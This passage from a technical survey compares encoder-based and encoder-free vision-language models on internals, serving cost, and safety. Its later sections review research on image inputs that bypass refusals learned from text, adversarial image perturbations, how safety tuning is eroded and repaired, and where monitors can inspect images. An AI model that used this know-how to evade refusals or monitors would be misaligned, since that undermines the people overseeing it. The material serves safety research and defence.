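In Gemma, similarity stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then dropped rapidly, so the first quarter of the network processes images in much the same way whatever text precedes them. In Inkling-Small, the context had almost no effect on the visual tokens until layer 10 and only a slight effect after that.

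High CKA doesn't prove that text has no effect. If a caption shifted the vectors of all images by the same amount, subtracting the averages would hide the shift. Harwath and colleagues' patching test addresses this by checking whether early interaction affects the model's answers. They used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions that each require both an image and a sound recording. The test has three steps:

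1. Run the question, the image and the recording through the model separately up to layer $L$, with padding in place of the missing inputs so that every token keeps its position.
2. Join the three sets of vectors in the usual order.
3. Run the remaining layers on the joined sequence and record the answer.

Gemma normally answered 40.4% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy stayed near that level when the inputs remained separate up to about layer 12, but fell to the 25% expected from guessing when they stayed separate for longer. Inkling-Small normally scored 43.8%, and its accuracy also fell when the inputs were joined after layer 12, but only to about 37%. So neither model seems to need image, sound and text to interact in its early layers, at least for these questions. Because Gemma's normal score was only 15 points above chance, the test could miss a small benefit from early interaction.

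Inkling-Small's decline is surprising, since its visual tokens hardly respond to context at any layer. The special tokens that mark where each kind of input begins and ends may explain the decline. Their vectors changed sharply after layer 12 when the researchers kept the inputs separate, so Inkling-Small apparently gathers much of the combined information in these tokens.

Brown and colleagues saw something similar in a smaller model. In their 28-layer encoder-free model, the visual tokens kept changing through layers 4 to 13. When they added vision-only weights to the first eight layers, most of the change happened in those layers.

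Gemma's early layers are mediocre general-purpose image encoders. Harwath and colleagues tested the vectors from layer 10, which worked best overall, on ten classification and grouping tasks without training the model further. SigLIP2-base and DINOv2-base are small dedicated encoders.

| Task | Gemma 4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP2-base | DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 83.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
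| Textures | 71.9 | 79.5 | 75.9 |
| Traffic signs | 48.1 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Pet breeds | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| Grouping dogs by breed | 50.4 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| Average of all ten | 58.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |

Gemma's first 12 layers come close to the dedicated encoders on satellite images but do badly at telling animal breeds apart. Its later layers may make those distinctions, so these scores don't measure how well the complete model recognises animals. The first 12 layers hold 2.73 billion parameters, many more than either encoder, but they also have to process text and sound.

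Harwath and colleagues argue that encoder-free models spend some of their training relearning skills that a developer could take from an existing encoder. They suggest initializing the early layers with an encoder's weights, or training those layers to imitate an encoder, which EVE and VoRA already do.

### Are the pretrained weights necessary?

Ge and colleagues attribute the encoder's contribution to its pretrained weights, while Brown and colleagues found that pretraining is unnecessary. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the two groups training for different lengths of time.

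Ge and colleagues had decided in advance to continue their run with an untrained copy of SigLIP 2 only if layout information on documents or screenshots reached 0.10 nats after 6 billion tokens. It stayed below 0.01 nats on both, so they stopped after 8.1 billion. Brown and colleagues' runs were longer, even in a side experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The table converts their compute into an equivalent number of text tokens and estimates the number of images from the data mix and the average tokens per image.

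| Study | Language model | Tokens, in billions | Images processed | With pretrained encoder | With encoder from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 0.16B | 8 | About 12 million | 0.47 nats of layout information | 0.007 nats |
| Brown and colleagues, side experiment | 1B | Up to 32 | Up to 30 million | 28.7 to 29.2 average score | 28.6 |
| The same, trained twice as long | 1B | Up to 64 | Up to 60 million | 33.2 to 33.9 | 34.6 |
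| Brown and colleagues, main comparisons | 1.7B and 4B | 56 to 1,110 | About 50 million to 1 billion | No consistent advantage | – |

The side experiment covers the period when a model begins to read text in images. After the shorter training run, the model with the new encoder averaged 9.7 on reading and chart questions, not far above the 3.7 of a larger model that received only blank images. After a run twice as long, it scored 22.1. The models with pretrained encoders scored 8.0 to 8.8 after the shorter run and 19.1 to 20.7 after the longer one, so pretraining didn't help them read sooner.

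Training length may not account for the whole difference. Brown and colleagues measured scores after a final tuning stage, which trained the new encoder further with three passes over 7 million samples, while Ge and colleagues measured theirs during pretraining. The pretrained encoders in the side experiment had also learned from roughly a billion image-text examples, compared with 40 billion for SigLIP 2. Nobody has yet trained a new encoder alongside a decoder for hundreds of billions of tokens and compared its layout information with that of SigLIP 2.

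The two studies are nevertheless compatible if pretraining gives an encoder an advantage that a new encoder can match within tens of billions of tokens. Removing the encoder without adding vision-only weights elsewhere has a longer-lasting effect, which Brown and colleagues still found at their largest budgets.

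## What do the two designs cost to run, and which do developers choose?

When a user sends an image with a question, an encoder-based model runs the encoder and connector, processes the visual tokens along with the question, and then generates the answer. An encoder-free model replaces the encoder and connector with a light input module, but it still has to process the visual tokens and question and generate the answer.

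### Where the time goes

Time to first token covers everything up to the start of the answer:

$$T_{\text{first}}=T_{\text{image}}+T_{\text{read}},\qquad T_{\text{total}}=T_{\text{first}}+(n-1)\,t$$

Here $T_{\text{image}}$ is the time taken by the encoder and connector, or by the light module that replaces them. $T_{\text{read}}$ is the time the language model takes to process the visual tokens and the question, which also produces the first answer token. The answer has $n$ tokens, and each one after the first takes time $t$.

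The language model reads all the visual tokens and the question in one pass, so $T_{\text{read}}$ depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic. Writing the answer takes a separate pass for each token, and for each pass the processor has to fetch the model's active weights from memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) uses this to estimate the maximum writing speed of several open models on a device that can read 614 gigabytes per second from memory. By the same calculation, Gemma 4 12B, with 24 gigabytes of weights, needs at least 39 milliseconds per token, or almost four seconds for a 100-token answer. An encoder would not change this time, because it runs only once, before the answer starts.

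Hugging Face reports that on an H100 graphics processor, an input module like Gemma 4 12B's runs roughly 50 times faster than a SigLIP encoder. This speedup applies only to $T_{\text{image}}$. If a laptop needs 0.5 seconds to run the encoder and then 1.2 seconds to process the image and question tokens, the speedup cuts the time to first token from 1.7 to 1.21 seconds, or by 29%. With a 100-token answer at 39 milliseconds per token, the whole request drops from about 5.6 seconds to 5.1, or by 9%. The saving is a larger share of the total when the answer is short, as when an agent only has to return the position of a button.

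### How much work the encoder adds

An encoder can add more computation than its size suggests. LLaVA's encoder adds only a few percent to the language model's arithmetic, but Gemma 4's encoders process nine patches for every visual token. At about two operations per weight for each patch, the 550-million-parameter encoder needs about 9.9 billion operations per visual token.

The table compares this with the language model's work on the same token. It uses Google DeepMind's parameter counts for Gemma 4, excluding embeddings.

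| Model | Image encoder | Encoder operations per visual token | Language model operations per visual token | Encoder's work relative to the language model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 150 million | 2.7 billion | 3.7 billion | 72% |
| E4B | 150 million | 2.7 billion | 7.9 billion | 34% |
| 12B | None | 0.05 billion (patch projection) | 21.8 billion | 0.2% |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million | 9.9 billion | 5.6 billion | 177% |
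| 31B | 550 million | 9.9 billion | 58.6 billion | 17% |

These estimates leave out attention's comparisons between patches, which would raise the encoder's share for large images. Even without them, the 26B-A4B's encoder does more arithmetic on an image than its language model does, because the language model uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Adding the same encoder to the 12B model would increase its arithmetic per visual token by 45%.

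However, an encoder-free model can lose this saving if it needs more visual tokens to capture the same detail. Gemma 4 12B reads documents much better with 1,120 tokens than with 280, but processing an image with 1,120 tokens takes about 24 trillion operations. If adding the 550-million-parameter encoder let it read equally well with 280 tokens, the total would be about 9 trillion. No such version exists, so it's unclear whether an encoder would help that much.

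The encoder-free Inkling-Small also uses extra tokens for small images. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), the developers enlarged such images for their tests, up to twice the original length or 2,048 pixels on the longer side. Doubling both sides quadruples the number of patches, and the decoder has to process each one.

### Measured delays

Brown and colleagues measured time to first token on a single H200 GPU with 16 requests at once. Each request had 256 text tokens and one 448-pixel image, which gives 1,024 visual tokens at their patch size. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the encoder-free design was fastest, followed by the design with vision-only weights in the language model's early layers, and then the encoder-based design.

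The last two designs had the same number of vision-only parameters and similar accuracy, so the difference in speed comes from where those parameters are. The encoder has 27 layers, all of which must finish before the language model can start. The other design puts its vision-only weights inside layers that the language model runs anyway, and they share its attention step. Copying the language model's first few layers for visual tokens, as CogVLM does with every layer, was about as fast for up to 0.4 billion extra parameters, but slowed down more as the number grew.

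With the same number of vision-only parameters, images added nearly the same delay with a 4-billion-parameter language model as with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. An encoder of fixed size therefore accounts for a smaller share of the wait as the language model gets larger. If developers enlarge the encoder too, the advantage of moving its parameters into the language model grows.

Mono-InternVL's developers reported a much larger improvement, cutting time to first token by up to 69%. Brown and colleagues based their speed test on Mono-InternVL's, but point out that the earlier gains also reflect other efficiency changes. Removing an encoder could by itself cut that time by 69% only if the encoder took more than twice as long as the language model takes to read the input. Counting only the amount of arithmetic, the encoder in Gemma 4 26B-A4B comes close to that ratio, but those in the dense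 Gemma models don't.

A busy server usually handles text and image requests in the same batch. With a separate encoder, only the image requests wait for the encoder to run. If the vision-only weights are inside the language model, they run in the same passes as text-only requests, so users who sent no image may also wait a little longer.

The designs train at nearly the same speed. Brown and colleagues found that, with the 4-billion-parameter language model, the encoder-based design trained 3% slower than the encoder-free one, and that the design with vision-only weights trained as fast as the encoder-free one.

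### Memory on servers and phones

At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 4's larger image encoder takes up 1.1 gigabytes. That is less than 2% of the memory the 31B model needs, and it would be less than 5% for the 12B model if it had such an encoder. The 12B model also lacks the smaller models' 305-million-parameter audio encoder, which would take another 0.6 gigabytes. Google DeepMind says removing the encoders also reduces memory fragmentation, where free memory is split into pieces too small to use.

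Memory is much tighter on a phone. Google DeepMind's most compressed version of E2B takes only 0.8 gigabytes for text, but its image encoder originally needed 400 megabytes to process an image. Storing the encoder's weights and intermediate results as 8-bit numbers halved this to 200 megabytes. With this change, the encoder's delay was also 44% lower than that of the previous generation, Gemma 3n, on newer hardware.

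Google DeepMind kept the encoder in the E2B and E4B and removed it only from the 12B. The smallest models would seem to gain the most from dropping it, since even 200 megabytes is a quarter of the compressed language model's size. Google DeepMind may have kept it in them because a small decoder has less capacity to spare for learning to process images. Hugging Face similarly says that a language model may not need an encoder if it is powerful enough and has trained on enough images.

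### Reusing the encoder's work

An encoder's output depends only on the image, so a server can save and reuse it. In LLaVA-1.5, an image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes at two bytes per number. If ten users ask about the same product photo, the server has to run the encoder only once.

A server can also save the decoder's work. A language model stores the keys and values of every token it processes so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. If the next request starts with the same text and image, the server can reuse them, whether or not the model has an encoder. This skips the decoder's pass over that text and image as well as any encoder pass, while reusing saved encoder output skips only the encoder pass. But keys and values take up far more space than encoder output, about 300 megabytes for one image in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5,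 and they are no longer valid if the text before the image changes.

Newer models have narrowed this gap in storage. Gemma 4 12B can store the keys and values for 32,000 tokens in 0.28 gigabytes, enough for 28 images at its largest token budget per image. Saving encoder output is therefore most useful when the same images appear in different conversations.

When the encoder is separate, a company can also run it and the language model on different groups of processors, and add processors for the encoder when more images arrive. Only the encoder's output has to travel between the groups. An encoder-free model handles image patches and text on the same processors, which is simpler to set up but harder to adjust to the mix of requests.

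### Fine-tuning one network or several parts

Hugging Face argues that encoder-free models are easier to fine-tune. Developers who adapt an encoder-based model usually freeze the encoder, so it doesn't improve, and they have to keep the separate parts working together. In an encoder-free model, the whole model trains at once. For example, if a hospital's scans look nothing like the pictures in the original training data, fine-tuning can change how the model processes them from the first layer on.

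Freezing the encoder is optional. In Gemma 4 31B, the encoder accounts for less than 2% of the weights, so freezing it saves little memory when a developer trains the whole language model. However, a frozen encoder's output for each training image never changes, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it. For LLaVA's three passes over about 80,000 images, the stored vectors would take up about 42 gigabytes.

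Tuning an encoder-free model only on text, such as legal documents, can make it worse at understanding images, because the training changes the same weights that the model uses to recognise shapes and letters. A separate encoder would remain intact, although the language model might still become worse at using its output. Mixing some images into the tuning data should reduce the problem in both designs.

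Separate parts are also easier to exchange. Koukounas, Mastrapas and colleagues (2025), at the search company Jina AI, built a 2.4-billion-parameter model by joining a SigLIP 2 encoder to a Qwen3 language model. At the time, it had the best results on multilingual questions about images among open models of about 2 billion parameters. The developer of GLM-5.2-Vision reused the encoder of another vision-language model, Kimi-K2.6. Developers can't reuse the vision part of Gemma 4 12B this way, because the same layers process images, text and sound.

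### What developers use in late 2026

Most well-known open models still have an image encoder. The table's descriptions of Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer and Inkling 2 Small come from Brown and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | How images enter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Google DeepMind | Encoder with 150 million parameters, frozen during pretraining |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 31B | Google DeepMind | Encoder with 550 million parameters, frozen during pretraining |
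| Gemma 4 12B | Google DeepMind | Encoder-free |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Encoder trained from scratch with the language model |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Frozen encoder |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | Alibaba | Encoder |
| GLM-4.6V (2025) | Z.ai | Encoder and connector |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Encoder-free, with a four-layer module that processes each patch separately |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Encoder with 292 million parameters |

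The Qwen and GLM models in the table are a year old, and Alibaba has since released others, such as Qwen3.8-27B.

Developers who keep the encoder disagree about how to train it. Google DeepMind's two frozen encoders are easy to reuse, and each serves two Gemma models of very different sizes. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI gave up this ease of reuse and trained a new encoder, MoonViT-V2, together with the language model. Brown and colleagues modelled their own encoder on MoonViT-V2, and their experiments support joint training. Meta froze the encoder in the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, although in those experiments, which Meta researchers helped run, a frozen encoder did worse than one that kept training.

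Thinking Machines Lab switched to a conventional encoder for Inkling 2 Small, which it announced on 5 November; the first Inkling models didn't have one. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the new model's gains in coding, vision and reasoning to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pretraining and a large run of reinforcement learning. Because so much changed at once, the encoder's contribution can't be separated from the rest.

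One motive may have been to read charts and screens better. On CharXiv, a test of questions about scientific charts, the first Inkling-Small scored 77.4% without tools, behind two other open models of roughly similar size, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (80.8%) and MiMo V2.5 (81.0%). Thinking Machines Lab also says Inkling 2 Small can look at the websites, games and 3D designs it is building and correct them, which requires it to notice small visual errors.

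The image encoder added little to the size of Inkling 2 Small. The model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. The encoder is equivalent to less than 2% of the active parameters and about 0.05% of the total.

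## How does the choice of design affect safety?

Most chat models learn from text to refuse harmful requests. Training such a model to use images can make it less likely to refuse, and even a model that still refuses harmful text requests may comply when the request includes a picture. The design determines which weights the vision training changes and whether developers can repair the visual part separately.

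### Why refusals learned on text can fail on images

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 972 harmful requests, each in a text-only version and a version that combined text with an image. Every model refused fewer of the versions with images.

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% |
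| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

Two AI judges rated at least 97% of the pairs as having the same intent. The models usually understood the requests they failed to refuse. When the four open-weight models didn't refuse a request with an image, 83 to 98% of their answers addressed it at least in part.

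To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues examined the vector of the last input token, which carries much of what the model has gathered about a request just before it answers. Using text alone, they subtracted the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the model refused. This gives a direction, $\hat d$, which they scaled to length one. They then moved the vectors of 20 harmless inputs along this direction until the model began to refuse, and took the median distance as a threshold, $\tau$. For an input $x$ with an image, the quantity

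$$\delta(x)=(e(x)-\mu)\cdot\hat d-\tau$$

is positive if the request has crossed into the region where the model tends to refuse. Here $e(x)$ is the last token's vector at a chosen layer, and $\mu$ is the average of that vector over harmless inputs with images.

When the researchers moved harmless image inputs by the threshold distance, the four open-weight models refused 68 to 92% of them. When they moved the inputs equally far in the opposite direction or at right angles, the models refused at most 18%. The refusal mechanism learned from text therefore still works when an image is present, but harmful requests with images often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests crossed the threshold, compared with 42.6% of those with images. In LLaVA-1.5, 31.9% of harmful text requests crossed it, and none of those with images did.

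Images can also move a request toward refusal. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that even harmless images shifted the last token's vector toward refusal in Gemma 3 4B. When they strengthened the refusal direction at one layer, the model rejected 96.4% of harmless images. Both studies found that images shift the vector for reasons unrelated to safety, but the direction of the shift seems to depend on the model.

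Newer models do better when the harmful request is in words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Five of them, including Gemma 4 31B, refused more than 90% of harmful text requests whatever image came with them. When only the photograph was harmful and the text neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates varied much more, from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, with Gemma 4 31B at 89.1%. When the image contained harmful text instead, the models refused 62 to 100% of the time, probably because they read the words and applied what they had learned from text.

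This helps explain why Qwen2.5-VL lost so many refusals in the *MMAligner* test. In that test, the model often needed the picture to understand what the user wanted, whereas the direct requests used by Li, Zhang and colleagues were harmful even without a picture. Their ten models include four that the developers describe as natively multimodal. These four also depended mainly on text for refusals, so training on images from the beginning evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself. Gemma 4 12B isn't among the ten, so the study can't show whether removing the encoder makes a difference.

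### How vision training weakens earlier safety training

LLaVA's developers trained all of Vicuna's weights during instruction tuning. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured the effect by giving LLaVA and Vicuna text-only harmful requests. On XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 26.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 9.5% for Vicuna.

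Some of LLaVA's training samples were unsafe. An automatic classifier flagged 247 of them, but retraining without them lowered the figure only to 22.5%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found a much larger loss of safety in Llama-2-Chat 7B, a model with extensive safety training. Although they removed samples with unsafe text or images from LLaVA's data before training on it, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on text requests and reached 96.2% on requests with images. Its general text ability hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

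The original Llama-2-Chat was also too cautious, refusing 68% of XSTest's harmless questions. After vision training, it refused only 19.6%. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, which reduced needless refusals but is dangerous when a question is harmful.

### Repairing the refusals

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first public safety dataset for vision-language models, to restore refusals. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with suitable answers. Each harmless image comes with one harmless and one harmful request, so the model can't learn to refuse based on the image alone. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 7B on this data, mixed with 5,000 of LLaVA's ordinary training samples, took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs.

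| Data used for further tuning | Harmful requests about safe images, answered | Requests about harmful images, answered | Harmless XSTest questions, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 72.6% | 91.2% |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary samples | 85.1% | 56.6% | – |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| VLGuard and ordinary samples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.8% |

Text-only safety data eliminated harmful answers on a basic text test but did little to reduce them for requests with images. When tuned on VLGuard alone, without the ordinary samples, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions.

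Lee and colleagues got a worse trade-off when they tuned their Llama-2 model on VLGuard after its vision training. Harmful answers fell to 0.7% on both text and image tests, but the model refused 73.2% of harmless questions, and its MME score dropped from 61.2 to 2.0. One likely reason is that they used no ordinary samples in this stage. They recommend instead combining the weights of a safety-tuned model with those of one that is better at vision.

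The method in *MMAligner* is more precise. It uses the refusal region that the model already has and trains harmful requests with images to move into it. For each such request, the loss is

$$L=\lambda_1\ln\left(1+e^{-\delta(x)}\right)+\lambda_2\max(0,\delta(x))^2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term is large while the request is outside the region, and the second keeps the training from pushing it too far in. A separate loss holds the vectors of harmless requests near their original values. Without the first term, most of the improvement disappeared. Without the second, the models still refused but scored lower on ordinary tasks.

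Training on only 200 pairs of requests raised the average refusal rate of the four open-weight models from 38% to 99.8% on 772 other harmful requests with images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data raised it to 67.3%. The repaired models also refused more than 99% of the requests in VLGuard's test set, which they had not trained on. Their average scores fell by about 1.1% on MMBench and 1.6% on MMStar, another test of image understanding. Attackers who knew the method and had full access to the model still got harmful answers in up to 30% of cases.

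The size of the improvement is uncertain because LLaVA's reported refusal rate before the repair is 25.4% on the 772 test requests but 0.6% on the full set of 972 from which they come. The two measurements must therefore differ in their prompts or scoring. MMBench and MMStar are also weak tests of over-refusal because they contain few harmless questions that look risky.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied requests to locate things in images, gives some support to *MMAligner*'s account. Safety tuning moved Qwen3-VL's vectors for harmful requests from 0.23 to 0.56 on a scale where higher values are closer to refusal, but moved those for harmless requests only from 0.15 to 0.25.

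### Would frozen text weights help?

CogVLM's visual expert leaves the text weights frozen during pretraining, so the base model must respond to harmful text requests exactly as Vicuna does. A fully tuned model such as LLaVA may respond differently from the language model it was built on.

None of these studies compares the same model with frozen and trained text weights, so whether freezing also helps with images can only be inferred. Zong and colleagues tested ten models, including CogVLM, on VLGuard, and all ten often answered harmful requests. These results don't isolate the effect of freezing, because the models were trained on different data and CogVLM's instruction tuning may have changed its text weights.

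Freezing the text weights may not be enough to keep a model safe. Text that follows an image draws on the visual tokens, so the image can still shift the request's representation out of the region that triggers refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that the refusal mechanism survived even in models whose text weights had changed, yet those models still failed to refuse many harmful requests that included images.

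Changing fewer weights isn't a reliable substitute for freezing them. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with LoRA, it answered 31.0% of XSTest's harmful questions, compared with 26.5% for the fully trained version. With the unsafe samples removed, the two versions were about equal. The researchers suspect that LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples.

Developers can also try to repair refusals while leaving the text weights frozen. Zhang and colleagues tested this by tuning only the connector, which raised the average refusal rate to 70.8% but cut MMBench scores by about 10%. Nobody appears to have tried tuning a visual expert on safety data instead. This might work better because a visual expert has far more weights, spread over every layer, and it would still leave text-only answers unchanged.

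Encoder-free models that start from a chat model may be at greater risk of losing their safety training. The long image training that weakened EVE's instruction following probably weakened its refusals too, although its developers don't report testing this. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 4 12B on images before tuning its behaviour, so the model had no earlier safety training to lose, and the tuning could include images from the start.

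### When many models share one encoder

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also make a model misbehave. To test resistance to such changes, researchers set a limit on how far each colour value may move. A limit of 4/255 means at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP encoder, so a weakness in CLIP can affect both. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) found that models were vulnerable to altered images regardless of which language model they used. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributed 77 to 82% of the vulnerability in the driving models it studied to the image encoder. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) points out that freezing the encoder during instruction tuning may leave it without defences.

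A shared encoder also allows a shared repair. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned a copy of CLIP, called FARE, with the loss

$$L(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original image, $z$ is an altered version within the limit $\varepsilon$, $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. Training reduces the largest difference that any permitted change can cause. Because the target is always the original encoder's output for the clean image, the new encoder still produces vectors that existing connectors and language models can use. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

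Schlarmann and colleagues put the same repaired encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. On images altered by up to 4/255, LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests rose from 1.0 to 26.3, and OpenFlamingo's rose from 0.4 to 14.3. On unaltered images, however, LLaVA's average fell from 76.2 to 65.0. *AdPO* (2025) describes a related method that uses a whole vision-language model during training but updates only its encoder, so other models can use the updated encoder.

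### Stronger encoders and their limits

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that staying close to CLIP's original output makes the repair easy to install but limits how much it can achieve. They trained LLaVA around AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as LLaVA's usual CLIP that had learned from altered images during large-scale training on image-text pairs. The table gives average scores on two captioning and four question-answering tests, with image changes of up to 8/255 in the "altered" columns.

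| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions, clean | Captions, altered | Questions, clean | Questions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with altered images in instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The new encoder performs better than FARE on both clean and altered images, but existing models must be retrained to use it. It also reduced toxic answers in tests with altered images, although it wasn't trained to do so.

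Adding altered images to LLaVA's instruction tuning helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, adding them lowered the caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores on altered images fell to zero.

Robust encoders can share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on one robust encoder often carry over to others, while attacks on ordinary CLIP mostly don't. If every developer adopted the same kind of defense, one new attack could affect all their models.

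An encoder-free model such as Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder, so flaws in CLIP don't automatically affect it, but its developers can't swap in a repaired CLIP either. They would have to make the decoder itself robust. Simply adding altered images during instruction tuning might not work, since it failed with ordinary CLIP, though that result comes from an encoder-based model.

Many recent encoder-based models have lost some of this advantage as well. An encoder trained together with its language model, as in Kimi K3, produces vectors that only that model can use, so a standard replacement for CLIP wouldn't work without retraining.

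No published study appears to directly compare how well the two designs withstand altered images. A fair test would need attacks adapted to each model and pairs of models trained with the same data and compute, like those that Brown and colleagues trained.

Adding random noise to each image before it enters the model is a simple defence that might work with either design. When Malik and colleagues tried this with LLaVA, scores on altered images rose from near zero to about the level of robust models, and scores on clean images hardly changed. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker with complete knowledge of the system, and nobody seems to have tested it on an encoder-free model.

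### Where can a monitor inspect an image?

An image encoder gives developers a fixed place to check images. In LLaVA-1.5, a small classifier could examine the 576 vectors CLIP outputs and block an image before it reaches the language model, Vicuna. If several models share a frozen encoder, as Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 31B do, the same classifier works for all of them.

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to an image moved its CLIP vector much more if the image had been altered. A monitor could encode each image twice, once with added noise, and flag it if the two vectors differ too much. The researchers used this measurement to explain their noise defence and didn't build such a monitor. It would be of little use for a model with a robust encoder, where noise affects the vectors of clean and altered images similarly.

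A check at the encoder can't catch every harmful input, because the encoder has no access to the user's question. Many of VLGuard's test cases combine a harmless picture with a harmful request, and an image filter would let those pictures through. To catch these cases, a monitor has to examine the text too, or read the language model's internal vectors after image and text have interacted. *MMAligner* lists one method of this kind, HiddenDetect, which flags malicious inputs without changing the model's answers. Such a monitor doesn't depend on an encoder, so it should be possible in both designs.

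The early layers of an encoder-free model might be able to take the encoder's place for monitoring. In Gemma 4 12B, roughly the first 12 layers act as an implicit encoder, so a monitor could read the visual tokens after about layer 10. This would add little computation because the model has to run those layers anyway.

Nobody appears to have built a safety monitor on Gemma's early layers. Such a monitor would probably work less well than one on a dedicated encoder, since these layers were worse at telling images apart in Harwath and colleagues' tests. Fine-tuning can also change the layers, so developers would have to test the monitor again after every update. They could instead run a separate encoder only as a filter, but this would use some of the time and memory that the encoder-free design saves. The filter might also miss an altered image that affects Gemma but not the filter's encoder.

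Monitors for images may need to be more complex than those for text. In the ten models that Li, Zhang and colleagues studied, about five directions in the internal space captured the signals for refusing harmful text, while the signals for refusing harmful images needed at least 50. A monitor also has to allow for the general shift that any image causes in this space. D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average vector for plain images in random colours, which made harmful and harmless images easier to separate. This correction requires no harmful images, which are hard to collect.

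### What developers tested and disclosed

Adept released Fuyu-8B without safeguards, and its model card reports no safety tests.

Google DeepMind filtered Gemma 4's training data and tested the models' answers to both text and images, with external safety filters switched off so that the results would reflect the models themselves. It reports "minimal policy violations" across all model sizes, improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and few unjustified refusals. But it gives no figures for these tests and no separate result for the encoder-free 12B model, so outsiders can't use the tests to judge whether removing the encoder affected safety.

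Thinking Machines Lab publishes scores for Inkling on two safety benchmarks. FORTRESS tests how well a model resists harmful requests and whether it still answers harmless ones, while StrongREJECT tests only the first. Higher scores are better on all three measures. The comparison model, Kimi K2.6, has an image encoder.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests | StrongREJECT |
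|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |

These scores provide no evidence that encoder-free models are less safe in general, but they also provide little evidence about how safely the models handle images. The company reports that it paid attention to whether safety behaviour was consistent across text, images and sound, but it publishes no separate scores for each.

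According to its model card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that involve role-play or indirect wording. The card advises developers not to rely on the model's refusals alone and to add outside filters such as Llama Guard, which classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. The Inkling-Small card gives the same advice.

### What open weights change

A company that offers a model only through its own service can keep filters in place, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this for their copies. Users can leave out the recommended filters, and a repaired encoder or safer version helps only those who install it.

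Anyone who has the weights can also train the safeguards away. LLaVA's instruction tuning unintentionally weakened refusals, and *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in agents. Deliberate removal need not take longer than a repair like VLGuard's, which took less than an hour. CogVLM's frozen weights do not prevent this, because anyone who has them can unfreeze them, and encoder-free models are equally vulnerable.

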